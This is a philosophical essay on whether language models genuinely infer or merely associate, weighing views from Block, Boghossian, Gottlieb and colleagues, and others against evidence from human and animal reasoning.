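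This reverses the usual complaint that a machine only mirrors reasoning because it just follows its rules. People who make that complaint would see the logic program as the clearest example of something that doesn't reason, while Lawrence and Maasch see it as one of the clearest examples of something that does. They doubt that a machine is reasoning when it *doesn't* follow rules. A critic can consistently make both complaints by holding that reasoning requires rules and also something more. But the critic then has to say what else is required, because "it only follows rules" isn't an objection by itself.

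The definition is too strict in one respect. Lawrence and Maasch insist that a reasoner apply its rules exactly, "not partially, not approximately, not sometimes". If a pupil forgets to carry a one while adding, her step would not count as reasoning. It is more natural to say, as Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum can, that she has the right rule and made a slip in applying it. Lawrence and Maasch make no claims about human reasoning, but it would be odd to hold machines to a standard that most people sometimes fail to meet.

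It is too broad in another respect, because a system may choose its rules at random, or always choose the rule that leaves its beliefs unchanged, and its steps will still be valid. Lawrence and Maasch accept this because they want to separate whether a system reasons from whether it reasons well.

### Simulated storms and simulated sums

Kempt and Lavie require less of the process and count a model's imitation of thinking aloud as reasoning. They understand reasoning as an ability to solve problems or produce new information by one's own intellectual capacity, and they think it can be purely behavioural. They think a model's reasoning is brittle because the model lacks common sense and because one early mistake can spoil everything after it.

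Kempt and Lavie support the behavioural view by pointing out that much human reasoning looks similar to a machine's. A child can learn long division by copying the steps without knowing why they work, but when she divides 1,728 by 12 and gets 144, she has still worked out the answer. Adults also rely on shortcuts they don't fully understand. Kempt and Lavie think it unfair to compare a machine only with people like Newton.

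Simulating a storm doesn't produce one, because a storm needs moving air and water, and the simulation has only numbers that stand for them. But a simulation of addition does add, because adding needs only symbols for numbers and steps that relate them in the right way. The familiar objection that simulating something isn't doing it therefore applies to reasoning only if reasoning, like a storm, needs something a simulation lacks.

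If Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum are right, inference is like adding, where to simulate the process is to carry it out, because whether a step is an inference depends on how structured representations lead to one another. If Boghossian is right that taking the premises to support the conclusion is a conscious state, a simulation might leave that state out, as a simulated storm leaves out the rain. The comparison can't settle the dispute, because we have to know what reasoning is before we can tell whether it is more like adding or more like a storm. But it does show that "it's only a simulation" is no objection to the claim that a machine reasons until someone says what the simulation lacks.

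A real answer is not enough to make a simulated sum a real sum. A parrot that happened to squawk "125" when someone asked for 68 + 57 would also have given the real answer. This is a problem for Kempt and Lavie's claim that reasoning can be purely behavioural.

### The machine that looks everything up

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block turned this problem into a general argument. People could type only finitely many different conversations in an hour. Block imagined a huge team of programmers listing all those in which one side's remarks are sensible, perhaps by asking what his Aunt Bertha would say. When someone types a first remark, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second line. When the person replies, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three lines and prints the fourth line of one of them.

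The machine would always have a sensible answer, but Block says that it has the intelligence of a toaster. If it made a clever pun, the programmer who thought of the pun would deserve the credit. He compares the machine to a man who plays two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The grandmasters deserve the credit for the man's brilliant chess.

Nobody could build such a machine. Block roughly estimates that there are 10^15 meaningful sentences of twenty words, so a conversation of a hundred sentences could go in 10^1500 ways, far more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that the machine need only be possible in principle, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence *is*. Someone might amend that claim to require that an intelligent system give sensible answers without needing resources that grow exponentially with the length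 of the conversation. But this adds a condition on how the system works inside, and Block wanted to show that intelligence depends on such conditions.

Good answers are still evidence about the process that produces them. No real machine could store a table of all those conversations, so one that answers well on a very wide range of new subjects must be doing something other than looking up stored replies.

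Most defenders of machine reasoning can agree with Block about this, because an account of the process explains what is wrong with his machine. Given the premises about rain and wet streets, it may print the right conclusion, but it has no general way of handling "if". Its answers about streets and zebras are separate entries, so one could be deleted without affecting the other, whereas damage to the part of the logic program that handles "if" would remove both. Smithies notes that Searle's Chinese room, as Searle describes it, also uses a look-up table. Some of our reluctance to credit the room with understanding may therefore come from the table rather than from the fact that it runs a program.

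Lawrence and Maasch have more trouble with Block's machine. Their definition allows a rule to be any function from beliefs and evidence to new beliefs. A table of conversations defines a function, and the machine applies that function exactly. The machine therefore seems to reason validly, even though they contrast reasoning with memorization elsewhere. They could avoid this conclusion by requiring each rule to cover many cases with different subject matter, which is close to what Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum already require.

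Block accepts that a machine could be intelligent. If engineers gave it general ways of learning and solving problems, he writes, its intelligence would be its own, just as ours is our own even if we owe it to our parents' efforts. He also accepts that a reasoner could work differently from us. He imagines Martians who write for our journals and enjoy our films, but turn out to process information quite differently. He thinks it would be chauvinism to decide on those grounds that they had never been intelligent. His argument rules out some processes but leaves open how many others would count as intelligent.

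Another of Block's examples is harder for the process view. A computer starts with the position and velocity of every particle in a philosopher's body and calculates how they will move. It uses the results to control a robot, which behaves exactly as she would. The computer stores no ready-made answers, but Block thinks it is only mimicking someone doing philosophy by calculating the paths of particles.

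This is less convincing than Block's table. A phone can imitate an old pocket calculator by simulating its circuits one by one. If someone enters 68 + 57 and gets 125, it would be strange to say that nothing added the numbers because the phone was simulating circuits. A simulation of every particle in the philosopher's brain would also reproduce whatever structures carry her thoughts, and those structures would lead to one another in the same pattern as in her. Block's description might then be true of the computer but not of the philosopher it simulates, much as the man who memorized Searle's rule book might not understand Chinese even if a system inside him did.

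## The view that language models associate and do not infer

Someone can accept that a machine would be reasoning if it carried out the right process, and still deny that language models carry out that process. Stoljar and Zhang deny that they do, and so do Gottlieb and colleagues, but for different reasons.

### The argument from rationality

Stoljar and Zhang call a thinker rational if most of its inferences are correct. An inference is correct if the beliefs it starts from entail its conclusion or at least confirm it. Their argument is:

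1. If a language model thinks, it is rational.
2. If a language model thinks, it is not rational.
3. So a language model does not think.

Premises (1) and (2) can both be true, but only if the model doesn't think.

Premise (2) depends on a claim about the model's evidence. Suppose a model concludes that ripe bananas are yellow. According to Stoljar and Zhang, it can start only from facts about the word "bananas", such as how often "yellow" appears near it, and these don't support a conclusion about fruit. The model would be confusing a word with the thing it names, like someone who thought that bananas have seven letters. They allow that the model's conclusions, like its evidence, might be about words. Its inferences might then be correct, but it would be thinking only about words.

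Premise (1) is only that thinkers mostly infer correctly, so it is compatible with the many mistakes psychologists have found in human reasoning. Stoljar and Zhang defend it by imagining an individual whose beliefs never support its conclusions. They think this individual is better described as a non-thinker than as an extraordinarily bad thinker.

Premise (2) is doubtful, because facts about words can confirm conclusions about the world. Someone who had never seen a banana might learn that people writing about the colour of ripe bananas nearly always use the word "yellow". If she also had reason to think that people usually tell the truth about fruit, this would be good evidence that ripe bananas are yellow. Millière and Buckner reply differently that if training can give a model internal states that represent the world, as Coelho Mollo and Millière argue, then the model's premises may already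 be about bananas.

Goldstein also argues that models aren't rational, claiming in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* that anything that works by predicting the next word will give incoherent probabilities. For example, a model might give a 60% probability to rain tomorrow and a 50% probability to no rain. If it bet accordingly, it would pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains and 50 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it doesn't, and so lose ten cents whatever the weather. But this shows only that models fall short of perfect rationality, as people do. Stoljar and Zhang need the stronger claim that most of a model's inferences would be incorrect. *Are language models rational?* also raises the question of whether norms of coherence apply to models. If they don't, a model with incoherent probabilities is neither rational nor irrational.

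### Bad inferences are still inferences

Gottlieb and colleagues dispute premise (1). They argue that an irrational model would still be making inferences, though incorrect ones, and would therefore be thinking, because to infer is to think.

"Incorrect" doesn't seem to cancel the noun it describes, as "kosher" does in "kosher bacon". Someone who sees a straight stick as bent still sees the stick, and the main theories of inference likewise count mistaken inferences as inferences. Boghossian's gambler infers, though badly, and Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum allow for bad built-in rules. Buckner's lioness could mistakenly attack a giraffe standing in sand slightly too shallow to trap it, and get kicked in the head.

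This is convincing about single inferences, but Stoljar and Zhang were imagining someone who never gets an inference right. A chess player who moves a bishop like a knight is still playing chess, but someone who has never made a legal move is not. Reasoning may be similar, so a creature that made only bad inferences may be impossible even though bad inferences are common. Premise (2) is therefore the easier one to reject, since it requires most of a model's inferences to be bad.

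### Extinction and counterconditioning

Gottlieb and colleagues doubt that language models infer, so they also doubt that the models are irrational. But they point out that something arational, meaning neither rational nor irrational, can still think. When "salt" makes someone think of pepper, she is thinking, though she hasn't reasoned well or badly. They argue that if language models have thoughts about the world, all of their thinking is probably association of this kind.

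The fact that a neural network consists of weighted connections is not enough to show that language models associate and do not infer. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Associationist Theories of Thought* explains, such a network can run a program that handles symbols by rules, and many philosophers think the brain does just that. Gottlieb and colleagues instead base their argument on what it takes to change a thinker's habits of thought.

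Psychologists traditionally recognise two ways of breaking an association. In extinction, one thing keeps appearing without the other. A dog that has always heard a bell before meals will salivate at the sound, but it will gradually stop if the bell repeatedly rings without food following. Counterconditioning attaches the opposite value to something. A person who likes ducks, for example, may stop liking them if they repeatedly appear with something unpleasant.

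Reasons don't break associations. Someone who vomited after eating lutefisk, a Nordic fish dish, may feel sick at the smell of it even after she learns that somebody poisoned her portion. Offering people $50,000 to stop associating salt with pepper wouldn't help them do it. By contrast, a person can stop making an inference as soon as she learns that a premise is false, as in Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's banana example.

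Gottlieb and colleagues turn this difference into a test:

1. If only extinction or counterconditioning can directly change a transition between thoughts, and reasons can't, then the transition is probably associative.
2. Only extinction or counterconditioning can directly change a language model's transitions, and reasons can't.
3. So a language model's transitions, if it makes any, are probably associative.

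The word "directly" excludes interventions such as brain surgery, which could disrupt an inference as easily as an association. The defense of premise (2) covers four ways of changing what a trained model does.

A language model learns to predict text during pre-training, which engineers can later continue on new text. A model trained only on Noam Chomsky's sentence "colorless green ideas sleep furiously" would always produce "furiously" after "sleep". If engineers then continued its pre-training on Wikipedia, where "furiously" rarely follows "sleep", it would gradually switch to something like "peacefully". This looks very much like extinction, in which a learned association weakens because one item keeps appearing without the other.

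Engineers can also fine-tune the model on people's ratings. A model trained on internet forums might tell a user "that's a stupid question". Raters give this reply low scores, and training adjusts the weights until the model stops producing it. Gottlieb and colleagues regard this as counterconditioning, like using a shock collar to teach a dog to stay in the yard. They don't assume the model feels anything, because a low score only has to make the reply less likely.

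A third option is to change a setting such as temperature, which controls how often the model picks less probable words. A model asked where Paris is might always answer "France" at temperature zero but sometimes answer "France, which is in Europe" at a higher temperature. Changing the temperature neither conditions the model nor gives it a reason, but Gottlieb and colleagues set this option aside as indirect. They compare it to using electrodes to make a person think of food whenever she does mathematics, which would reveal nothing about how she thought before.

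These comparisons are reasonable, but they don't show that the model's transitions are associative, because conditioning can presumably change inferences too. A student who got an electric shock whenever she inferred a certain conclusion might well stop inferring it. To tell whether the model's transitions are associative, we need to know whether reasons can *also* change them, and that depends on the fourth option, chatting with the model.

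### Whether a prompt can give a model a reason

Gottlieb and colleagues deny that what a user says in a chat can be a model's *motivating* reason, the one that guides what it does. Health is a reason to eat vegetables, but a child may eat them only to please her parents. Similarly, if a model says that Baltimore is the capital of Texas, a user can point out that Baltimore isn't in Texas, and the model may then correct itself. The user seems to have given the model a reason, and Gottlieb and colleagues grant that the user has mentioned something that counts against the claim, but not that it can be the model's reason for the correction.

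They argue that a consideration can be someone's motivating reason only if she believes it. A model's beliefs, if it has any, lie in its weights, which don't change during a conversation. The model therefore can't come to believe what the user tells it, so it can't act on that information as a reason. They add that this holds whether motivating reasons are beliefs, the propositions people believe, or facts, because on each theory a person has to believe or know something before she can act on it.

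The claim about where a model's beliefs lie is plausible for standing beliefs, the kind people still have when they are asleep. But Gottlieb and colleagues also count passing judgements as thoughts. When a receptionist tells a visitor that the lift is broken, the visitor turns towards the stairs for that reason, whether or not she will remember it tomorrow.

Patterns of activity in a language model's network could play the part of temporary judgements. Each piece of text in a prompt produces such a pattern, which the model uses to compute later words. The patterns change throughout the conversation even though the weights don't. They may not amount to judgements, but Gottlieb and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that models have mental states, and the frozen weights don't rule out temporary judgements among those states.

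They could reply that acting for a reason takes a lasting belief, but this is hard to accept in the case of people who can't form new long-term memories. Suppose a woman with this condition sees a wet pavement and concludes that it rained. Her daughter tells her that the neighbour's sprinkler was on, and she says it may not have rained after all. Ten minutes later she has forgotten the conversation, looks at the pavement, and again concludes that it rained. The conversation didn't change her long-term beliefs, just as a conversation doesn't change a model's weights. But the sprinkler was surely her reason for changing her mind. If acting for a reason took a lasting belief, she couldn't have acted on anything she had learned since her memory failed.

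Gottlieb and colleagues also find it a bit forced to say that chatting changes a model, because its weights stay the same. But people's general tendencies often stay the same when they learn a reason. A woman with a normal memory who hears about the sprinkler will change her conclusion about this pavement but still infer rain from wet pavements elsewhere.

Suppose a company trained its model every night on that day's conversations, so that a user's correction at noon changed the model's weights by morning. The conversation at noon would be the same without that night's training. It would be strange if what happened overnight determined whether the model had responded to a reason at noon.

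The overnight training wouldn't count as giving the model a reason either, because Gottlieb and colleagues classify further training as extinction or counterconditioning. They suspect that newer methods of editing a model's weights are similar. It is therefore hard to see how a model could pass their test. If a correction changes the weights, they will call it conditioning. Otherwise, they will say that the model can't believe it.

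Gottlieb and colleagues consider the less demanding proposal that a prompt gives a model reasons by redirecting its attention. Language models do have a mechanism called attention, which determines how much each earlier piece of text affects the processing of a later one. But Gottlieb and colleagues reply, following the philosopher Susanna Siegel, that attention is rational or irrational only if an inference controls it. An employer who skips parts of a CV because of a conclusion she drew from prejudice is attending irrationally, but someone who turns towards a gunshot isn't. So we would have to know whether the model infers before we could decide whether its attention can be rational or irrational. This reply is fair, but it leaves open whether prompts can give a model reasons, and premise (2) is that they can't.

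### Learning from examples in a prompt

A model can also pick up a pattern from examples in a prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. Suppose a user writes that x = 1 gives 3, x = 2 gives 5 and x = 3 gives 7, and asks what x = 4 gives. The model answers 9, which fits the rule 2x + 1. If the examples were 3, 6 and 9 instead, the natural answer would be 12. Gottlieb and colleagues grant that this looks like real learning and not much like associative learning, especially if the model is using a rule.

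This is a problem for premise (2), which says that *only* extinction or counterconditioning can directly change a model's transitions. If three examples can change the model's output for x = 4 in some other way, the premise is false, even if the examples aren't reasons. The only way to save the premise is to say that a prompt never really changes a model's transitions, which returns us to the point that the weights are frozen.

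This example is weak evidence of inference, because 3, 5, 7, 9 is a familiar series and a model could continue it without using x. A more informative test would be to tell the model that 7 gives 15, 40 gives 81 and 2 gives 5, and then ask what 19 gives. The answer, 39, doesn't continue any familiar series.

Psychologists have used similarly rapid learning as evidence against associative theories of the human mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how Susan Carey's team showed children two trays that differed only in colour and asked for "the chromium tray, not the red one", using "chromium" to mean olive green. All the children handed over the right tray, and more than half still remembered the word in a later test. This was a problem for theories that say people build up associations slowly. By the same reasoning, a model that uses an invented word correctly after a single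 mention seems to be doing more than associating.

However, neural networks can also learn new words from one example if they have first been trained on a great many other words. The slow training adjusts the network until it can learn quickly. This may mean that association can do more than its critics thought, or that associative training can produce a system that no longer works by association. If the second is true, Gottlieb and colleagues could be right about how a model learns during training but wrong about how it works afterwards.

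Some studies of first impressions come even closer to their test. People read about a man who broke into a building and appeared to ransack it, then learned that he was rescuing people from a fire. Their automatic attitude toward him, which many psychologists would have considered an association, immediately changed from negative to positive. Researchers took this as evidence that such attitudes aren't purely associative. If one sentence in a prompt reverses a model's assessment of the man, and an irrelevant sentence doesn't, it would be unfair to ignore that result just because the model's weights are frozen.

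### Appearing to infer the best explanation

A related argument is about inference to the best explanation, which means concluding that something is true because it would best explain the evidence. If there are footprints by the window and a laptop is missing, a burglary may be the best explanation. But new evidence, such as a message from a friend apologising for borrowing the laptop, can overturn this conclusion.

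Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, argue that language models only appear to make such inferences. They say models generate text from learned associations between words, and the results look like reasoning because people reasoned in the texts the models learned from. They imagine a user who asks why a car might not start on a cold morning. The model's answer lists a weak battery and thick engine oil as possible causes, with the battery as the most likely "based on your description", though the user has described nothing except the cold. A mechanic might give the same answer, but Floridi and colleagues think the model is only repeating the way people usually end such explanations.

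In another example from Floridi and colleagues, Alice finds Bob unconscious beside a spilt cup of coffee. In the model's answer, he may have slipped on the coffee or fainted, and slipping is plausible because of the spill. Floridi and colleagues think models produce such explanations too readily, when a person might say they need more information.

These examples illustrate how a model could seem to reason without doing so, but they aren't experiments. The argument therefore depends mainly on the claim that models are stochastic, meaning they produce words according to probabilities. Yet Floridi and colleagues accept that some probabilistic programs effectively infer the best explanation. A medical diagnosis program, for example, can calculate which disease is most probable given a patient's symptoms. Since using probabilities doesn't rule out inference, the important difference must be that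 a language model assigns probabilities to words rather than to hypotheses about diseases or batteries.

But a model might need to weigh such hypotheses to predict the words. If a text describes a car's symptoms in detail and then says "the most likely cause is", working out the most likely cause would be a good way to predict the next words. To assume that a model isn't doing this, just because it predicts words, would be what Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy.

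Floridi and colleagues consider the objection that models sometimes do better than people on tests of reasoning. They reply that a model may have seen many similar problems in training, like a student who has learned to recognise a type of exam question, and that it may fail if the format changes. This is a good reason to test models on new problems. But if a model also solves those, it isn't enough to say that it must have seen something similar, because almost any problem resembles some earlier one in some way.

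They also say that models come up with hypotheses but don't test them against reality unless someone adds other systems, and that needing these additions proves their point. This argument is less persuasive for an agent, which can change a suspect line of a program, run the program again, and drop its hypothesis if the fault remains. The agent needs tools to do this, but a mechanic also needs a meter to measure a battery's voltage, and we still say that she made the inference.

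### What would count against the view

A better test than the one about weights would be whether new information changes only the conclusions it bears on, even when the subject is unfamiliar. Suppose a user tells a model that every zorp is blick unless someone has heated it, and that the object on the table is a zorp. The model should conclude that the object is blick. It should withdraw this conclusion if the user adds that someone has heated the object, but not if the user adds that someone has painted it. The model can't have learned an association between "zorp" and "blick" in training. Doing well on many such cases, with different invented words and different kinds of exception, would be strong evidence against the view that the model only associates. If it lost track of the premises whenever the words were unfamiliar, the view would be much more plausible.

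Evidence from inside the models could also count against this view. Gottlieb and colleagues cite research suggesting that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, don't keep track of which value belongs to which variable, as a system that reasons by formal rules must. But Millière and Buckner describe an experiment that points the other way. Researchers trained a transformer on programs in which one variable can get its value from another. To find the value of *a*, for instance, the network might have to trace *a* to *b* and *b* to 7. At first it relied on shortcuts tied to particular contents, but it later developed a general method that worked for any variables and values. The researchers confirmed this by altering the network's internal activity and observing how its answers changed.

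That network learned from programs rather than ordinary text, so it may not be typical of language models. But Millière and Buckner also cite evidence that language models can develop a general mechanism for syllogisms. It should handle "all mammals can fly, whales are mammals, so whales can fly" the same way as an argument with a believable conclusion. Other parts of the model, which contain its knowledge of the world, can override the mechanism when a conclusion that follows is hard to believe. The model may then give the wrong answer, as people often do with such arguments, but a model that only associated would not have this mechanism at all.

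## Whether human reasoners see that their conclusions follow

If people often reason without seeing that their premises support their conclusions, then a machine that doesn't see this may still be reasoning. According to an old argument, nobody could always see that their conclusions follow, at least if seeing this means accepting one more statement.

### Carroll's tortoise

Lewis Carroll (1895), in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, imagined Achilles trying to get a tortoise to accept a simple piece of geometry:

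- (A) If two things are both equal to a third, they are equal to each other.
- (B) Two sides of this triangle are both equal to a third thing.
- (Z) Those two sides are equal to each other.

The tortoise accepts A and B, but not that Z must be true if they are. The conversation then goes roughly as follows.

1. Achilles asks the tortoise to accept (C), that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The tortoise agrees, and Achilles writes C in his notebook. But the tortoise points out that someone could accept A, B and C without seeing that Z follows from the three of them.
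2. Achilles asks him to accept (D), that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. The tortoise accepts this too, and asks what happens if he still refuses to accept Z.
3. Achilles answers that logic would force him to. The tortoise says that anything logic tells him is worth writing down, so Achilles adds (E), that if A, B, C and D are true, Z must be true. Until he has granted E, the tortoise says, he needn't grant Z.

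Months later they have written down a thousand and one steps, and the tortoise expects millions more.

The tortoise accepts each statement that Achilles adds to the notebook, but he does not infer Z from them. Achilles responds each time by adding another statement, which amounts to the claim that the inference would be a good one. Accepting that claim is not the same as making the inference.

The logic program described earlier shows the difference. Its programmer stored the sentences about rain as data and wrote a procedure that draws conclusions from them. If she replaced the procedure with the sentence "from A and 'if A then B', one may conclude B", stored as data, the program would have more data but would never conclude anything.

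### How the regress returns

Boghossian's taking condition leads to the same problem if taking one's premises to support a conclusion means believing that they do. Suppose a detective believes that the butler's fingerprints are on the weapon and that this supports the conclusion that he is guilty. If her second belief is another premise, she needs a third belief, that the two premises together support the conclusion, and so on.

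Boghossian agrees that the belief can't be a premise. He also objects to the suggestion that it stays in the background while the detective reasons from the fingerprints. He argues that a premise differs from a background belief in that we base our conclusion on the premise, and a theory of inference has to explain what it is to base a conclusion on something.

It is also unclear how the detective could have come to believe that the fingerprints support her conclusion. McHugh and Way (2016) use this example in *Against the Taking Condition* to point out that she seems to need to infer from a general principle about fingerprints and weapons that these fingerprints point to this butler. But that inference would require another belief about support.

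Thinking of reasoning as following a rule doesn't avoid these problems, because it can lead to an infinite regress. Boghossian considers the rule of answering any email that needs an answer as soon as it arrives. To follow it, someone has to know what the rule requires, notice that such an email has arrived, and infer that she must answer it now. If all inference is following a rule, and following a rule always takes an inference, nobody could ever make a first inference. Saying that this happens quickly and unconsciously in some part of the mind doesn't help because, as Wright remarks, the parts of a person are no better than the whole person at finishing an infinite series of steps.

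### Ways of stopping the regress

In 2012 Boghossian responded by treating rule-following as basic. Hlobil, in *Against Boghossian, Wright, and Broome on Inference*, quotes him as saying that we must either accept rule-following as something we can't analyse or try to do without the traditional idea of person-level reasoning. Treating it as basic stops the regress, because no inference has to come between a rule and its application. But if we can't say what following a rule consists in, it is hard to see how we could show that a machine conforms to a rule without following it.

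By 2018 Boghossian had gone further. He argued that a thinker's most basic takings come from intuition, so she doesn't have to infer them. He also argued that a taking can guide her without a further inference, as a tennis player's intention to hit a backhand if the ball comes to his left guides his stroke. Smithies replies that the player does make an inference, though not a conscious one. He intends to hit a backhand if the ball comes to his left, believes that it is coming to his left, and so forms the intention to hit one now.

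Whoever is right about tennis, the example helps Wright, who wants to drop the taking condition. He argues that any account that avoids a regress must at some point allow a rational step that the thinker makes without taking it to be a good one. Boghossian's tennis player goes from a general intention to a particular stroke in this way. Wright sees no reason to deny that some of these steps are inferences.

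Wright himself proposes that someone infers a conclusion if she accepts the premises and moves to the conclusion for the reason that she accepts them. He compares this to ordinary action. A woman goes to the kitchen because she wants a beer and believes there is one in the fridge. She doesn't also need to think that her desire and belief are good reasons for going.

Someone acting on her desires and beliefs doesn't consult a rule telling her to do what she thinks will get her what she wants. If she regularly failed to do such things when nothing prevented her, we would doubt that she had those desires and beliefs. Wright thinks basic rules of inference work similarly. Someone who often said she accepted that it had rained and that rain makes the streets wet, but never concluded that the streets were wet, wouldn't really accept those premises.

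Wright admits that this doesn't explain bad inferences that people make repeatedly. For example, someone may conclude that the streets are dry because it didn't rain, forgetting that street cleaners also wet them. Making this mistake can't be part of what it is to have the beliefs she starts from. Wright would say that she is making an inference because those beliefs are her reasons for the conclusion, but he has no account of what makes something a person's reason.

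### Inferences one thinks are bad

Hlobil thinks Boghossian, Broome and Wright all fail to explain why it is impossible, or at least seriously irrational, to draw a conclusion while judging that the inference is bad. Someone who did this would seem to contradict herself, but an inference is an act, and it is puzzling how a judgment could contradict an act.

Wright could say that it is irrational to act for a reason one considers bad, and Boghossian could say that it is irrational to follow a rule one rejects. Hlobil objects that this only moves the puzzle from inferences to actions or rules. Broome relies on the conclusion's seeming right. But someone who has measured the two equal lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion isn't irrational to believe that they are equal, even though they still seem unequal to her.

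This last objection is a little unfair to Broome. By "seeming right" he means an attitude that a person would give up if checking went against it, whereas the illusion persists even after the person measures with a ruler. But an attitude that responds to checking in this way is close to a belief, and Hlobil points out that Broome would then have to show how he avoids the regress.

McHugh and Way doubt that we need to find a contradiction to explain the irrationality. Suppose someone infers from her horoscope that she will pass a test, while judging that horoscopes don't support such conclusions. Going so badly wrong by her own standards may be enough to make her irrational, even if she has no hidden belief that horoscopes are reliable. They compare her to someone who believes something but also believes she has no reason to believe it. That person is irrational too, but believing something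 can't require believing that one has a reason for it, because then every belief would require another. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that only a hidden taking could explain the irrationality.

McHugh and Way also reply to Boghossian's argument about Fermat's Last Theorem by asking why an ordinary person couldn't take the axioms of arithmetic alone to support the theorem. If the answer is that people can only be so irrational, that limit could explain just as well why she can't infer the theorem directly from the axioms. This reply weakens what looked like the best argument for a difference in kind, but it doesn't settle what to say about a creature built to make that inference.

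Smithies argues that takings don't even separate inference from association. Suppose Boghossian's gloomy man does take his having fun as support for the claim that the world is full of suffering, but this taking sets off, by association, the thought that he is the King of Spain. He hasn't inferred that he is the King of Spain. His taking could also set off the thought about suffering by association, and then he wouldn't have inferred that either. Boghossian concedes that a taking must cause the conclusion "in the right way", but doesn't say what that way is. His critics also need premises to cause a conclusion in the right way, but they don't need takings.

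### Children, animals and quick inferences

Boghossian worried that his condition might be too demanding for children. In one of his examples, Luke and Drew are playing hide-and-seek. Luke sees Drew's bicycle leaning against a tree, thinks that Drew wouldn't have left it there if he were hiding behind the tree, and concludes that Drew must be behind the hedge. Luke seems to be reasoning, but he may not have the concept of one belief justifying another.

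In 2018 Boghossian arranged human inferences into grades:

| Grade | What the reasoner does |
|---|---|
| 2.0 | She asks herself what her premises support, takes the conclusion to follow, and knows which principle makes it follow. |
| 1.75 | She does the same, but doesn't know the principle. |
| 1.5 | She concludes at once that the streets are wet, without any explicit thought about what follows, though she could have such thoughts. |
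| 1.25 | She is a child who draws a conclusion just as quickly, but may not be able to think explicitly about what follows from what. |

He counts all four as inference in the sense that interests him, and excludes the "inferences" of animals, visual systems and machines. To include the lower grades, he has to say that the takings in them are tacit. He guesses that children have some notion of one thing following from another by the age of three or four, when they learn to distinguish appearance from reality, but says he doesn't know the research.

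Smithies thinks inference starts earlier. When they hear the front door open, a toddler may say "Dada!" and a dog may fetch a ball. Both seem to know who is there, and it isn't clear how they could know this except by inference. One might reply that the sound just reminds them of that person.

That reply is harder to give for the piping plover, an example Boghossian takes from Kornblith. This bird pretends to have a broken wing to lure predators away from its nest, but stops pretending for a particular animal once it learns that the animal is harmless. A frog, by contrast, keeps snapping at pellets rolled in front of it. Boghossian excludes the plover because he doubts that animals could have done otherwise, and so doubts that they control their thinking as people do.

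Smithies replies that animals and toddlers act for reasons even though we don't blame them for what they do. We may need to be able to reflect on our reasons to be responsible for an action or a conclusion, but we can have reasons without reflecting on them. This reply is convincing. It also weakens Boghossian's case for excluding machines on the ground that we don't hold them responsible, since we don't hold toddlers responsible either.

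Chimpanzees do well on a task that seems to call for deduction, but they may not be using logic. In the task, which Melis describes, an experimenter hides food in one of two cups behind a screen and then shows the animal that one of them is empty. In a 2023 study by Engelmann and colleagues, chimpanzees chose the other cup in 95% of trials. In a harder task, the experimenters put one piece of food in cup A and another in either B or C. The chimpanzees chose A, the only cup certain to contain food, just 51% of the time. The researchers took this as a reason to doubt that the chimpanzees had used logic even with two cups.

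Melis answers that the harder task also requires comparing probabilities, and that people who fail a university logic quiz can still make simple deductions. That is fair, but a chimpanzee might also succeed with two cups by searching the only place left, without being certain that the food is there. The results make it plausible that chimpanzees infer, but they are not evidence that chimpanzees think about whether one belief supports another.

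Adults, too, can reach a conclusion without knowing what they based it on. Siegel, in *Inference without Reckoning*, imagines a customer in a post office queue who is struck by the thought that the clerk is kind. The customer is responding to the clerk's tone of voice, her expression and the way she handles the packages, but couldn't identify these cues. Siegel counts this as an inference because the conclusion depends on information the customer has, and that information can support it well or badly.

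A defender of the taking condition could say that the customer takes *something* about the clerk to show kindness. But according to Siegel, the clerk's tone and expression lead the customer to the conclusion, not this vague thought. If the defender says instead that the customer unconsciously takes the tone and expression to show kindness, it is hard to see what this adds to saying that the customer responds to them.

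### What people say about their reasons

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reviews evidence that people often don't know what their reasons were, even when they have a moment to think. Sometimes they are unaware of what influenced them, and sometimes they are aware of it but don't realise it had any influence.

In their best-known example, described in *What We Don't Know About Shopping, Reading, Watching TV and Judging People*, researchers pretending to carry out a consumer survey asked passers-by in a mall to evaluate four identical pairs of nylon stockings. People preferred the pair on the far right to the one on the far left by about four to one. When the researchers asked for their reasons, nobody mentioned the pair's position.

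In 2005 the psychologists Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues tested whether people would explain choices they hadn't made. They showed 120 participants fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. On some trials they then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons, but on three others they used a card trick to hand over the rejected one before asking. Participants noticed at most about a quarter of these swaps, a failure psychologists call choice blindness. When they didn't notice, they usually gave reasons for preferring the face in front of them, and some mentioned details that only this face had.

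Nisbett (2006), in a short essay also called *Telling More Than We Can Know*, concluded that people are very unreliable at explaining their own actions, judgments and preferences. But *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptical readings of the stocking study are wrong about what introspection should be able to tell us. A shopper could know her reason for choosing a pair without knowing what caused her to have that reason. If she says she chose it for its softness, she may be right that it felt softer to her, and wrong only in assuming that the stockings themselves made it feel that way.

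This defence works less well for the photographs. If someone says he chose a woman for her earrings, and the woman he chose wasn't wearing any, earrings weren't his reason. So people's explanations of their choices can be false even when they are sincere and fluent. We don't conclude from such errors that people never reason, which is worth remembering when a language model gives a false account of how it reached an answer.

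These experiments were about preferences, and choosing a face is not much like deducing something from premises, so research on deduction gives a more direct reason for doubt. The psychologist Peter Wason devised a task in which participants see four cards, showing, for example, E, K, 4 and 7. They must choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that any card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The right choice is the E and the 7, since only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. Most people get this wrong, but most succeed when the rule is that a sealed letter must have a 50-lire stamp, which has the same logical form. If people simply saw what follows from a conditional, it is hard to explain why the rule's subject should matter so much.

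Melis also discusses experiments by Thompson and colleagues in which people's feeling that an answer was right depended more on whether the conclusion was plausible than on whether it followed from the premises. For some kinds of deduction, participants did no better when the experimenters told them to take their time and consider whether the step was logically valid. So people may often take their premises to support a conclusion, but they see that it follows less often than they think.

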